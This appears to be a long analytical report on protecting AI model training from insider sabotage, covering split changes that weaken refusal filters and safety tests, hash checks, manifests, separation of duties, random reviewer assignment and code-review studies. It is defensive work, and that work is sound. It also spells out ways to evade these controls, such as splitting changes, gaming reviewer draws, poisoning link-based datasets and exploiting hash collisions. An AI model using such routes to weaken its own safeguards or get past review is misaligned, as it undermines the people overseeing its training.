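The hash check would not stop this run. Two people approved each change, so every item in the right-hand column is in the register. Hashes stop changes that nobody approved, such as the May edit to Grok's prompt. The comparison is the useful part against a split change, because one person sees all four changes before the training starts.

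That person can then ask questions that none of the earlier approvers had reason to ask. The most obvious is what the old filter would have removed from the new dataset, which can be answered without training a model. Suppose the old filter would have discarded 4,800 of the 60,000 conversations and the new one discards 700. Then 4,100 conversations are in the run only because of the two changes together. The approver can read a couple of hundred of these in an afternoon. If the 4,100 conversations teach the model to comply with harmful requests, some of those in the sample will probably show it, unless the insider has disguised them as well as Phantom Transfer did.

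Shortening the test and lowering the threshold also interact. Suppose the new data would reduce the model's true refusal rate to 94 percent. Under the old rules, the model would have to refuse 1,960 of 2,000 questions and would have practically no chance of passing. Shortening the test alone would hardly help, because the model would still have to refuse 392 of 400. If the manager lowered the threshold but kept the full test, the model would pass about 3 percent of the time. With both changes, it would need to refuse only 380 of 400 and would pass a little under one time in four. This arithmetic assumes that the 400 remaining questions are typical of the original 2,000. If an insider chose which questions to drop, the model's chance of passing could be much higher.

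The launcher can start a job without the safety test or the threshold, so a manifest listing only the job's inputs would have shown the launch approver the new dataset, its share of training and the looser filter, but not the weakened tests. The manifest should also specify the tests and thresholds that will decide the release, and any request to change them after launch should go back to the launch approver. Otherwise the manager in the example could wait until training had started and then change the threshold.

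A real comparison would be much longer than seven rows. After four months, a busy company might have several hundred differences, and an approver who has to read them all will skim. Listing changes to tests, thresholds, filters and rewards first would help. The company could also ask each earlier approver to write down which other protections they were counting on. In the example, the filter's approver would have written "safety tests will reveal any harm", and the launch approver could see a few rows down that the safety test was now a fifth of its former length.

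The approved reference should move forward only when someone has reviewed the whole pipeline. If it moved with every launch, the comparison would soon cover only the past week, and a patient insider could make one change per run.

### Keeping approved files unchanged

A hash check verifies a file only at the moment the launcher performs it, so an engineer who can replace the file a minute later can make the job train on something nobody approved. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets people read a file but never alter it, and recalculating the hashes regularly. They want more than one person to authorize every dataset change, filter update and model deployment. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation the company applies to its data, and keeping audit logs that nobody can tamper with.

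Recalculating hashes will reveal an altered file only if the person who altered it cannot also alter the register, so the people who administer the storage should not administer the register. Logs can also show unusual timing, and OWASP suggests watching for changes to data outside office hours. Such a rule would have flagged the May edit to Grok, which was made at about 3 a.m., but it would also flag the many honest engineers who work at that hour.

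Write-once storage can conflict with the law, because a company may have to delete personal data or a work it had no right to copy. An insider could also invent a deletion request to destroy evidence. For source code, SLSA allows removal only to meet legal or privacy requirements. It recommends that each removal require an administrator and at least one other trusted person, and that the organization record it. An AI company could do the same for datasets and keep the hash of whatever it deleted.

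Even with good storage, a launcher can miss changes to the training data if it hashes only the dataset file. Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the text or images themselves. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, a large collection of links to images. Someone can replace the images behind the links without changing the list's hash, so the launcher has to hash the content that the model will learn from.

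Stored intermediate results cause a similar problem. Developers usually convert text into tokens once and reuse the result. SLSA describes a build system that labels each stored result with only the hash of its source file. An attacker can process the right file with the wrong options, and later builds will use the bad result because the label matches. In a training pipeline, the label should include the hash of the original text, the version of the filter and the code that did the conversion. Besides weights, OWASP lists tokenizers, vocabulary files, configuration and the code that runs the model as parts of a model, and changing any of them can change what the model does.

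SLSA recommends stronger hashes, such as SHA-256, over the older SHA-1. It warns that someone can construct a harmless file and a harmful one with the same SHA-1 hash, have the harmless file reviewed, and then submit the harmful one.

Long runs need a rule for restarts. When a machine fails, the job has to resume from its latest checkpoint, which did not exist when the run was approved. The launcher can accept that checkpoint automatically if a job under the same signed manifest produced it and nothing else has changed. If an engineer changes the settings during the interruption, the run needs a new manifest and another review by the approver. Otherwise, an insider could use a crash to change the run without approval.

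A manifest is less complete for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. The model writes its answers during the run, so nobody can hash them at launch. The manifest can fix the questions, the reward definitions and the scoring model, and the job can record the rest as it runs.

Banerjee and Aarne consider keeping a much fuller record, with some or all of the weights, settings, random seeds and data from every training step. They expect this to create major storage problems, and they are probably right. A model with five trillion parameters takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take about a million terabytes for the weights alone. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on storage and on checking a model's integrity during training. A company that cannot wait for that research will have to rely on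 periodic checkpoints and a record of which data the job used and in what order.

For deployment, Banerjee and Aarne also want someone independent to verify that the model going live matches the authorized checkpoint. The log should record who approved the release, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. If the model later starts answering requests it should refuse, investigators can consult the written statement of intended behavior instead of relying on people's memories. Companies may be tempted to leave this statement out because the intended behavior seems obvious at the time of release.

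### Which research runs can stay lightly controlled

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that the friction keeps companies from adopting them. They call for research into versions that would burden developers less. Suppose researchers launch 300 experiments a week, and a full review takes two people three hours each. Reviewing every experiment would take 1,800 hours a week, or 45 people working full time. At the same rate, reviewing two production runs a week would take 12 hours.

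Most experiments produce a graph and a checkpoint that nobody looks at again, so the company can exempt them from separate approval under certain conditions. Similarly, SLSA lets an organization protect its main and release code branches while leaving experimental ones open. This works because the checking program rejects releases from unprotected branches.

For research runs, the launcher can write a manifest automatically, without anyone's approval. The job may read approved data but cannot write to the stores that production uses, and its model cannot serve customers. Researchers should also be unable to alter each other's jobs, since ByteDance described its intern's target as a research project. Light control here means removing the second signature but keeping the access limits and the records. If an insider used an experiment to try out a split change, the manifest would record its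 components.

A few experiments need extra controls. Safety researchers sometimes remove a model's refusals on purpose, to study how easily they can be removed or what the model could do without them. With a company's strongest model, the result is dangerous even if nobody releases it, because an insider could use or copy it. Those runs should have a second approver, restricted storage and a deletion date.

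Promotion means using something from research in production. The clearest case is a research checkpoint that becomes the starting model for a production run. But a research model might also influence the released model without anyone copying its weights, by writing training text or scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Text from a research model that shares a base with the production model needs particular care because of subliminal learning.

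The launcher can enforce full review automatically. Research checkpoints and text written by research models are not in the register of approved versions, so a production run that lists either will fail the hash check until somebody submits the item for review. An earlier approval for research use should not count, for the same reason that SLSA ties approval to one context. The researcher may have had a good reason to train on unfiltered text, and the approver may have agreed only because the model would stay in research.

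The reviewer of a promoted checkpoint has to check how it was produced as well as how it behaves. To do this, the reviewer follows the manifests back through each earlier run to a model that has already been approved. If a manifest is missing, the safest course is to repeat the training in the production environment from approved inputs and then test the new model from scratch. This is inconvenient for a day of fine-tuning and not feasible for a pre-training run of several months. A sensible rule would therefore be to give full review at launch to any run that the company could not feasibly repeat, whether or not its owner calls it research.

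Sometimes only a number passes from research to production. A researcher finds that customers prefer a model that sees the new conversations twice as often, and mentions it at a meeting. A colleague then changes the setting in the production run. The launcher has nothing from research to reject because no file has moved, but the new value will appear in the comparison with the approved reference. The launch approver can ask which experiment supports it and read that experiment's manifest. If the experiment measured only what customers liked, and nobody checked what the model would refuse, the approver has good reason to hold the run until somebody does.

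## Choosing approvers so that colluders cannot supply them all

The register of approved versions can show that two people agreed to a change, but not whether they were colluding. Two-party review stops colluders only if they cannot arrange to be both of the people it requires.

### The k-person rule

Computer scientists define separation of duties precisely enough for a program to check it. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe a policy by the set of permissions needed to complete a sensitive task and a number, k. The policy holds if no group of k − 1 people has all of these permissions between them, so completing the task takes at least k people.

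Their example comes from *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987). A company buys goods in four steps: ordering them, checking the invoice, confirming the delivery and authorizing the payment. It might require at least three people per purchase and forbid anyone to both order goods and authorize payment. Suppose Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can place orders and check invoices. Checking each person's permissions separately would reveal no violation, because neither can both order and authorize payment. But together they can complete all four steps, which breaks the three-person rule.

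A program therefore has to check groups of people. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable in general, so no fast method is likely to work for every policy. The difficulty comes mostly from large values of k. In a company with 2,000 employees, a computer can manage the checks for a two-person rule (2,000), a three-person rule (about 2 million) and a four-person rule (about 1.3 billion).

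Companies often enforce such policies by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so nobody may be both a data engineer and a data approver. If an administrator later lets data engineers approve small datasets, one engineer can add a small dataset alone, even though the two roles are still exclusive. A weaker rule only forbids people from using both roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues point out that this does not separate duties, because someone can do half the task, log out, and log back in under the other role.

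### Rules that take account of history

The rules above are static, meaning that they limit which permissions a person holds at any moment. Li and colleagues describe how a job change can defeat them. An employee places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to authorize payments. He can then pay for the goods he ordered without ever having held both permissions at once. The same could happen at an AI company if an engineer loosened a filter, then moved to the testing team and shortened the test that would have shown the damage.

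A dynamic rule avoids this by keeping a history of each task. Anyone with the right training may perform any step, but nobody may perform two steps of the same purchase. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. They give an example of a dynamic policy from commerce and report that companies can implement it efficiently.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) extended the idea from single transactions to everything a person has already seen. Under this policy, a new analyst at a financial firm may read any client's confidential files. Once she has read one oil company's files, she may not read a competing oil company's, though she may still read a bank's.

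An AI company could treat the filter, the datasets, the safety tests and the release threshold for one model as competitors in this sense. A reviewer who approved a change to the filter could not approve a change to the other three until after the release. A single colluding reviewer could then approve only one part of the four-part example.

For this, the company would need enough reviewers to keep some in reserve. Brewer and Nash show that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are clients in its largest group of competitors, and that even this number may be too small. If five analysts all begin with the same oil company, none of them may then read its rival's files. Similarly, if every qualified reviewer approves a dataset in the first month, nobody can approve a necessary repair to the tests in the fourth.

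A more serious problem is that the rule prevents any approver from deciding on two parts of a split change. The honest person who approved the looser filter in March, counting on the safety test, is well placed to object when someone wants to shorten that test in May, but the rule sends the proposal to somebody else. A company can keep the protection and avoid much of the harm by showing the May proposal to the March approver as well. She could object, but her approval would not count toward the required number.

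### How a split change satisfies the policy

Li and colleagues explain that an organization writes a separation-of-duties policy by identifying a sensitive task, listing the permissions it needs, and then deciding how many people must cooperate. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) describes such a policy as setting a requirement for the task without referring to its individual steps. The organization therefore does not have to predict the order of events, although someone must still identify the task.

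Access systems list individual tasks, such as relaxing a filter, adding a dataset, shortening a test and moving a threshold. They have no entry for removing the model's safeguards, which these tasks can do in combination. In the four-part example, each change was a complete and legitimate task with an author and an approver, so each satisfied the policy. As many as eight people may have been involved, but none of them had to agree to the combined result.

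A company could write a policy that lists the four permissions in the harmful combination and requires that no three people together hold all four. This would stop one, two or three insiders from making all the changes themselves, but not an insider who persuades honest colleagues to make some of them. The rule counts those colleagues as participants because it is based on the assumption that people who complete a task together know what they are doing, and in a split change they may not.

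Such policies are still worth having for the most dangerous pairs of permissions. A rule that no one may change both a data filter and the safety test that checks its effects imposes little burden, and a program can verify it by examining each employee's permissions in turn.

### Who picks the reviewer

Many review systems let the author of a change ask a particular colleague to approve it. Suppose a company has 40 eligible reviewers, two of whom are colluding with an author who is not one of the 40. If the author picks the reviewer, they can choose one of those two and be certain of approval.

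If a program picks one at random, the chance of a friendly reviewer is 2 in 40, or 5 percent. For four changes in a row, with a new draw each time, it is

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625,

or about 6 in a million. If the company also requires four different reviewers, the chance is zero, because the author has only two friends.

These figures assume that the author gets one draw per change. If he can see who has been assigned, withdraw the change, and submit it again, he gets more. In 20 draws, the chance of getting a friend at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With 20 draws for each of four changes, the chance of getting a friend for all four rises from 6 in a million to about 17 percent.

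The simplest remedy is to send a change back to its first reviewer if the author withdraws and resubmits it. When that reviewer is ill or lacks the knowledge to judge the change, the program can draw a replacement and record the reason. Someone should look at authors whose changes often need replacement reviewers. An author might still rewrite a change enough that the program treats it as new, so the company should also count withdrawn changes.

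Timing can distort the draw too. If the program chooses only among people who are online, an author could submit at night, when five reviewers are working and two of them are his friends. His chance of drawing a friend would be 40 percent, compared with 5 percent if the program drew from the full list. Drawing from the full list does make some changes wait until morning.

Anyone who can edit the list of eligible reviewers can do better than either trick by adding friends or removing honest people. Changes to the list therefore need two-party review as well. A company can also check afterwards whether the draw was fair. If an author submitted 60 changes, each of the 40 reviewers should have received one or two of them on average. A reviewer who received 12 was probably not chosen at random.

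### When honest reviewers would approve anyway

Colluding reviewers help an insider only if honest ones would object. In the earlier arithmetic, honest reviewers approved all four harmless-looking parts about 81.5 percent of the time. Adding the two colluders to the 40 reviewers, with random assignment, raises this to about 82.3 percent. Random assignment therefore makes the colluders little help to the insider, but he still usually succeeds because honest reviewers approve the parts.

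The result is very different for a change that looks bad. Suppose honest reviewers would catch it 90 percent of the time. It passes with probability 10 percent if there are no colluders, 14.5 percent if there are two and a program assigns the reviewer at random, and 100 percent if the author can choose a colluder as the reviewer. Random assignment is therefore a good defense against an obviously bad change that relies on a corrupt approval. It also gives the insider a reason to split the change into parts that don't need one.

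Random assignment also makes it harder for reviewers to notice a split change, which the arithmetic above leaves out. If one person on each team reviewed everything, she might notice that the same safeguard had come up twice. With 40 reviewers and four random draws, the chance that anyone sees more than one of the four parts is only about 14 percent. A company that assigns reviewers at random therefore needs another way to bring the parts together, such as the launch approver's comparison of the whole run with the approved reference.

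### Larger quorums

A quorum is the number of reviewers who must agree. If the company draws two reviewers at random from the 40, only one of the 780 possible pairs consists of the two colluders. Two colluders cannot fill a quorum of three. The company does not know how many colluders it has, so the table also covers larger groups.

| Colluders among 40 reviewers | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
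|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.13% | 0 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 25% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

Adding a second reviewer cuts the risk from five colluders by about 11 percentage points, and adding a third cuts it by about one more. But each extra reviewer adds the same amount of work. If a company makes 500 changes a week and each review takes half an hour, one more reviewer per change adds 250 hours of work a week, or the full working time of about six people.

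A sensible compromise is to require one independent reviewer for most changes and two for those that directly affect a safeguard, such as filters, safety tests, rewards and release thresholds. Requiring more reviewers does little to catch a split change whose parts look harmless, because three honest reviewers can miss the same problem for the same reason.

### Expertise, reporting lines and rotation

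A random draw from 40 people is realistic only if all 40 can judge the change. Suppose only six of them understand the code that calculates rewards, and the author's two colluders are among the six, which is quite likely if he recruited people he works with. Drawing one approver from the six picks a colluder one time in three, and drawing two picks both colluders one time in 15.

The company could instead draw one reviewer from the six experts and one from the other 34. If both colluders are experts, they cannot supply both approvals. If one is in each group, they supply both approvals one time in 204. The non-expert reviewer will not follow every line, but can ask what the change does to the model's refusals and withhold approval until the answer makes sense. The author should answer, rather than the expert reviewer, so that the non-expert's review does not depend on the expert's.

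Reporting lines matter because a reviewer who is not a conspirator can still be pressured into approving a change. If the author's manager also decides the reviewer's pay and wants the change made quickly, the reviewer may approve it without looking closely. Choosing reviewers at random does not help if all the candidates work for that manager. Requiring at least one reviewer from another reporting line reduces this pressure, although reviewers from farther away usually know less about the work. Every reporting line ends with the same chief executive, so this requirement protects better against a team leader than against someone who can appoint the reviewers.

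Rotation means moving people between jobs so that the same author and reviewer do not work together for years. Accountants have long used it against fraud. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asked its members about cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The report covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $65,000 at organizations that used job rotation or compulsory vacations and $128,000 at those that did not. The median fraud lasted eight months in the first group and 12 in the second.

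Rotation probably accounts for only part of the difference in losses. All 18 of the controls that ACFE studied were associated with lower losses, and organizations with a written code of conduct had losses 50 percent lower than those without one. A code of conduct is very unlikely to have halved losses by itself. Careful organizations tend to have many controls, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

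For AI training, rotation is most useful in small groups of experts, where a random draw often returns the same few people. It also creates the job-change problem Li and colleagues describe. A company that rotates its staff should keep a history and bar people from approving tests of data or filters they changed before the last full review.

### Counting people instead of accounts

Requiring two approvals gives no protection if one person can give both. An employee cannot invent colleagues as easily as the xz attacker probably invented supporters, but he may have a personal account, an administrator account and an old contractor account that nobody closed. He may also know the password to an account that his team shares.

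Besides its two-person rule, SLSA requires the system that stores the code to document how it identifies people, and recommends linking each action to an authenticated identity. A company can also link every account to one entry in its personnel records and have the approval program compare those entries instead of usernames. Shared accounts should not be able to approve changes. Requiring a physical security key for each approval makes it harder to borrow a colleague's account, although two colluders could still lend each other their keys.

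AI agents make it much easier to act under several identities. An engineer might have one agent write a change, another review it and a third approve it, each with its own name in the log. All three agents should count as the engineer. Brewer and Nash applied the same rule to ordinary programs in 1989, defining a user as a human being and warning against treating each combination of a person and a program as a separate user. If each combination counted separately, an analyst could read the files of two competing clients by opening them with different programs.

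Some agents have no single owner. If six people can edit an automated reviewer's instructions, any of them could make it approve a change, so its approval should not count as a second person's when one of the six proposes the change. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on the security risks of trusted AI systems, includes malicious human insiders among those who might subvert such a system. The safest rule is to let agents object to a change but never supply one of the required approvals. Their objections can still be valuable because agents can read far more changes than people can.

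### Whether larger conspiracies are easier to expose

People who design these controls often assume that each extra conspirator makes exposure more likely. Suppose each colleague an insider approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting him. If he can choose his reviewer, he needs one recruit and runs a 10 percent risk. If a program picks the reviewer at random from 40 people, he needs 20 recruits for an even chance of a friendly approval on a single change, and the chance that at least one of them reports him is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. On these assumptions, random assignment both reduces the value of each recruit and makes it very risky to recruit enough of them.

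The best available figures on real conspiracies give this assumption little support. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) found that about half of its cases involved more than one perpetrator.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

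The median duration is the same for larger groups, although they should have been caught sooner if extra conspirators greatly increased the risk of exposure. Larger groups may be more likely to have someone talk but also better at hiding what they do, so that the two effects cancel out. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls more easily. Causation could also run the other way, if the biggest thefts need more people.

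The sample has a serious limitation: it contains only frauds that somebody discovered and an ACFE member investigated. It leaves out undetected conspiracies, and probably many that collapsed in the first week because someone refused to join and reported the plan before any money disappeared. If larger groups collapse early more often, the sample would not show it.

The figures on detection are more encouraging. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips. Most of those probably came from colleagues who noticed something odd, although conspirators may have sent some of the anonymous ones. In ACFE's breakdown of losses by method of detection, 341 cases began with a tip and only 16 with a confession. Colleagues are less likely to report a split change, because each part looks normal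 to them.

Fraud differs from sabotage of AI training in other ways. ACFE's definition covers people who misuse their employer's resources to enrich themselves. Stolen money leaves a gap in the accounts, but a model that refuses slightly less often does not. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the fraud tips, perhaps sometimes because they had lost money themselves, whereas users of an AI model can notice missing safeguards only after its release. The most common warning sign was living beyond one's means, which 39 percent of fraudsters did. An employee who acts from conviction might not change their spending.

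Only a third of the frauds came to light within six months, and the insider in the four-part example needs about four months. Even if conspiracies at AI companies came to light as quickly as fraud does, most would do so after the model's release.

Better evidence may be hard to find. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices for managing human insiders rest on limited evidence. The calculation with 20 recruits also assumes that each decides independently whether to report, which is most plausible when they join for money. People who share a political cause may all stay silent, and if they chose each other carefully, the tenth member may add hardly any risk of exposure. Threats can also keep recruits silent. A recruit whose family is in danger abroad has a strong reason not to confess, even if he hates what he is doing.

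A foreign intelligence service can reduce the risk further by recruiting two employees separately and telling neither about the other. The two don't need to communicate inside the company, and neither can betray the other. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group have the greatest potential to cause harm. Random assignment still works against such a pair because it does not depend on either confessing.

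A company can make reporting easier for frightened recruits and uneasy colleagues. In ACFE's cases, whistleblowers who went to a person instead of using a hotline or other formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor (the first contact in 32 percent of cases). Because that supervisor may be one of the colluders, employees need a way to report concerns to someone outside their own reporting line. A recruit who comes forward before the model's release should also have good reason to expect leniency.

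## What reviewers notice in a single change

Choosing reviewers at random can give each change an honest reviewer, but that reviewer may still not notice what is wrong with it. In experiments, honest reviewers often missed serious flaws that were fully visible on screen, especially when nobody had told them to look for security problems.

### Experiments with planted flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a 160-line change that let users register for a website. Most of them had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the change. When a certain error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand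 found both flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 | 28 |

Instructing reviewers to look for security problems raised the share who found the password flaw from 3 to 46 percent and the share who found MD5 from 21 to 61 percent. The paper's claim that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw is based on an odds ratio; the share who found MD5 only about tripled. Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone, although both had items that pointed to the planted flaws.

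Some reviewers missed MD5 because they were counting on somebody else. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Another expected that a different part of the software could change the setting. The approvers in the four-part example made the same kind of assumption. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake. An AI company could similarly send its reviewers real examples of changes that weakened a safeguard.

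Familiar flaws are much easier to find. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave each of 146 reviewers one of two versions of a program that failed to check what users typed. The first was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. The second accepted a negative number that gave the user an unfair benefit. Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 who reviewed the second.

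The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen more people found the textbook flaw, but only seven more found the negative number. Even knowing that something was wrong, 45 of the 66 never found the negative number. Some had noticed an ordinary bug in the same code and taken it for the vulnerability.

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a company that tells its reviewers to be suspicious can expect to spend time on false alarms.

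All of these people were reading unfamiliar code for a study. Employees know their own systems better, but they also have deadlines and colleagues they trust. Experiments on working projects would be more realistic, but they raise ethical problems. Researchers at the University of Minnesota withdrew a 2021 paper on getting flawed patches past Linux reviewers after developers objected that nobody had asked for their consent.

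Studies of past reviews have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite research on more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which only about 1 percent of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

A split change should be harder to catch than any of the flaws planted in these experiments, which were complete and could be found from the code on the screen alone. The earlier estimate of an 18.5 percent chance of catching a four-part change assumed a 5 percent chance of catching each part. That assumption does not look too pessimistic, given that only 3 percent of uninstructed reviewers noticed a program writing passwords into a log.

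### What an ordinary approval means

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied how Google reviews code, using 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million changes. Review there is informal, and the author and reviewer do not have to work on it at the same time. According to the paper, finding bugs is important but not the main purpose of review.

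According to a chapter on Google's methods, hosted by Abseil, one of the company's open-source projects, the primary goal of code review is to get another engineer to consent to the change. The author sends the change to one or more reviewers, and a reviewer who consents marks it "looks good to me". This is a sensible way to run a large software project, but the mark means a colleague is content for the code to go in, and an auditor who counts it as a check for sabotage is probably giving it too much credit.

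When a change affects a safeguard, a company can get more from the same reviewers by telling them to look for ways the change could weaken it. The results from *Less is More* suggest that this would help a lot for very little money. But the instruction would probably lose its effect if it appeared on every change. Each participant reviewed only one change, so the experiment did not test the effect of seeing the same instruction many times.

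### Why small changes help both sides

Software teams generally prefer small changes. A reviewer can follow 40 lines closely and think about what each one does with strange input, but will probably skim 2,000. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the median change in early 2025 was 35 lines long. The changes in the two experiments by Braz and her colleagues were about four times as long.

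The drawback is that a reviewer can see what a 35-line change will do but learns very little about why anyone wants it. If an engineer asks to raise a filter's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8, the reviewer can confirm within a minute that the edit does that, but can't learn from it that another team plans to add a dataset next month. Small changes may also get less scrutiny, since He and colleagues note that larger ones attract more attention from reviewers. An insider who splits a change is following his company's advice on good practice, and his record may look better than that of an honest colleague who submits everything at once.

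Requiring larger changes would do more harm than good. Suppose honest engineers make 1,000 serious mistakes a year, and reviewers catch 60 percent of them in small changes but only 40 percent in large ones. Combining the changes would let 200 more mistakes through every year to improve the odds of catching an insider who may not exist. It would not help much against an insider whose changes are split across different teams, because no single proposal would contain all the parts.

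A better compromise is to keep the edits small and also review the larger piece of work they belong to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call this larger piece a "contribution" and define it by its purpose and effect instead of its size, so one contribution may include hundreds of edits. One reviewer could check each edit line by line while another assesses how the whole contribution will affect the model. This works if authors honestly declare which contribution an edit belongs to. An insider can declare a different purpose for each part, so the company also needs ways to connect related changes without relying on what the author declares.

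### Training data that nobody can read

Reviewers cannot read every example in a large dataset. At 30 seconds each, 10 million documents would take one person about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Even reading them all would not show that the dataset is safe, because a model can pick up another model's traits by training on outputs that look unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 with data containing only lists of numbers.

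Software reviewers already have to review files they cannot usefully read. SLSA requires review tools to display the differences between two versions of a text file. For other files, it recommends showing something a person can interpret, such as the rendered picture for an image file or a verified record of origin for a program that exists only as machine code. A data reviewer has to rely on similar evidence, starting with where the examples came from and which model wrote any synthetic ones.

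The reviewer can also compare the stated purpose with a sample of the data. If the proposal says that a dataset will improve answers about tax, and 92 of 100 sampled conversations are about tax, the reviewer should ask about the other eight. The explanation may be harmless, such as a supplier who sells mixed batches. But if the model agrees in all eight to something it would normally refuse, the reviewer has found a problem without reading the rest of the dataset.

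The most useful evidence is probably a small trial run. The data team trains two copies of a small model from the same starting point, one with the new dataset and one without, and gives both the same harmful requests. Suppose the copy without the new data refuses 98 percent of 2,000 requests and the copy with it refuses 97 percent. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. With 400 requests, the same gap would be only four answers and could easily be due to chance. Training results also vary between runs, so the team should repeat both the training and the comparison before relying on the result.

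A trial run can still miss a backdoor, and a small model may learn something different from a large one. The result also depends on how the rest of the pipeline is set up at the time. If the filter is still removing the dataset's harmful examples, the trial will look fine. Anyone who later proposes loosening the filter should therefore have to run a new trial that includes the datasets already in use.

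Reviewers should ask for such measurements even when the author persuasively explains why the data is safe. Bodkin and colleagues would not expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, because nobody in the industry understands them well enough. An author who confidently explains why 60,000 new conversations cannot affect refusals is therefore claiming knowledge that nobody in the industry has.

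### More code and thinner reviews

Reviewers in 2026 have much more to read than the volunteers in these experiments did. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. This self-reported figure does not by itself show that anyone reviews the code less carefully. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

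A study by He and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
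|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before. The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a written comment fell from about 44 percent to about 31 percent.

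Comments are an imperfect measure of depth, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. There is also some contrary evidence. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. That is some reassurance about ordinary bugs, but engineers undo a change when they notice that it has broken something, and they would not notice if it slightly weakened a model's refusals. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its engineers' spending on the tools, so effects may be smaller elsewhere.

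Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. They counted human comments per thousand lines in changes that people had reviewed, and compared early 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. The rate fell to 36 percent of its early-2024 level in changes where they could detect AI use, and to 46 percent in other changes. People still reviewed about 80 percent of those other changes, roughly the same share as before, so an auditor who only checked whether each change had a reviewer would have missed the decline. Wordier code would also lower the comment rate, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of attention.

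A strict two-party rule would stop changes from going through with no human review, but it would not give reviewers more time. If the number of changes doubles and the staff does not grow, reviewers will probably satisfy the rule by approving more changes without comment. A company that cannot hire enough reviewers should decide in advance which changes need the most attention. Changes that directly affect a safeguard are the obvious candidates, and changes to an internal dashboard can get a lighter review.

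### Asking people what they understood

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct way to measure understanding. Independent auditors would pick a contribution and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the contribution until someone understood it. No developer has tried these audits, so nobody knows how well they would work or how much time they would take.

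The audits would need some changes before they helped against insiders. Auditors question the people who did the work, and an insider who made a harmful change would pass because he understands it. Auditors worried about sabotage should also question the approver, asking what they expected the change to do to the model and how they checked.

Random selection is also a poor way to find one insider. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25 percent of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Such audits could reveal that a whole team had stopped reading what it approves. But at a company that makes 500 changes a week, a random sample of 17 changes per quarter would have only about a 1 percent chance of including any of an insider's four changes.

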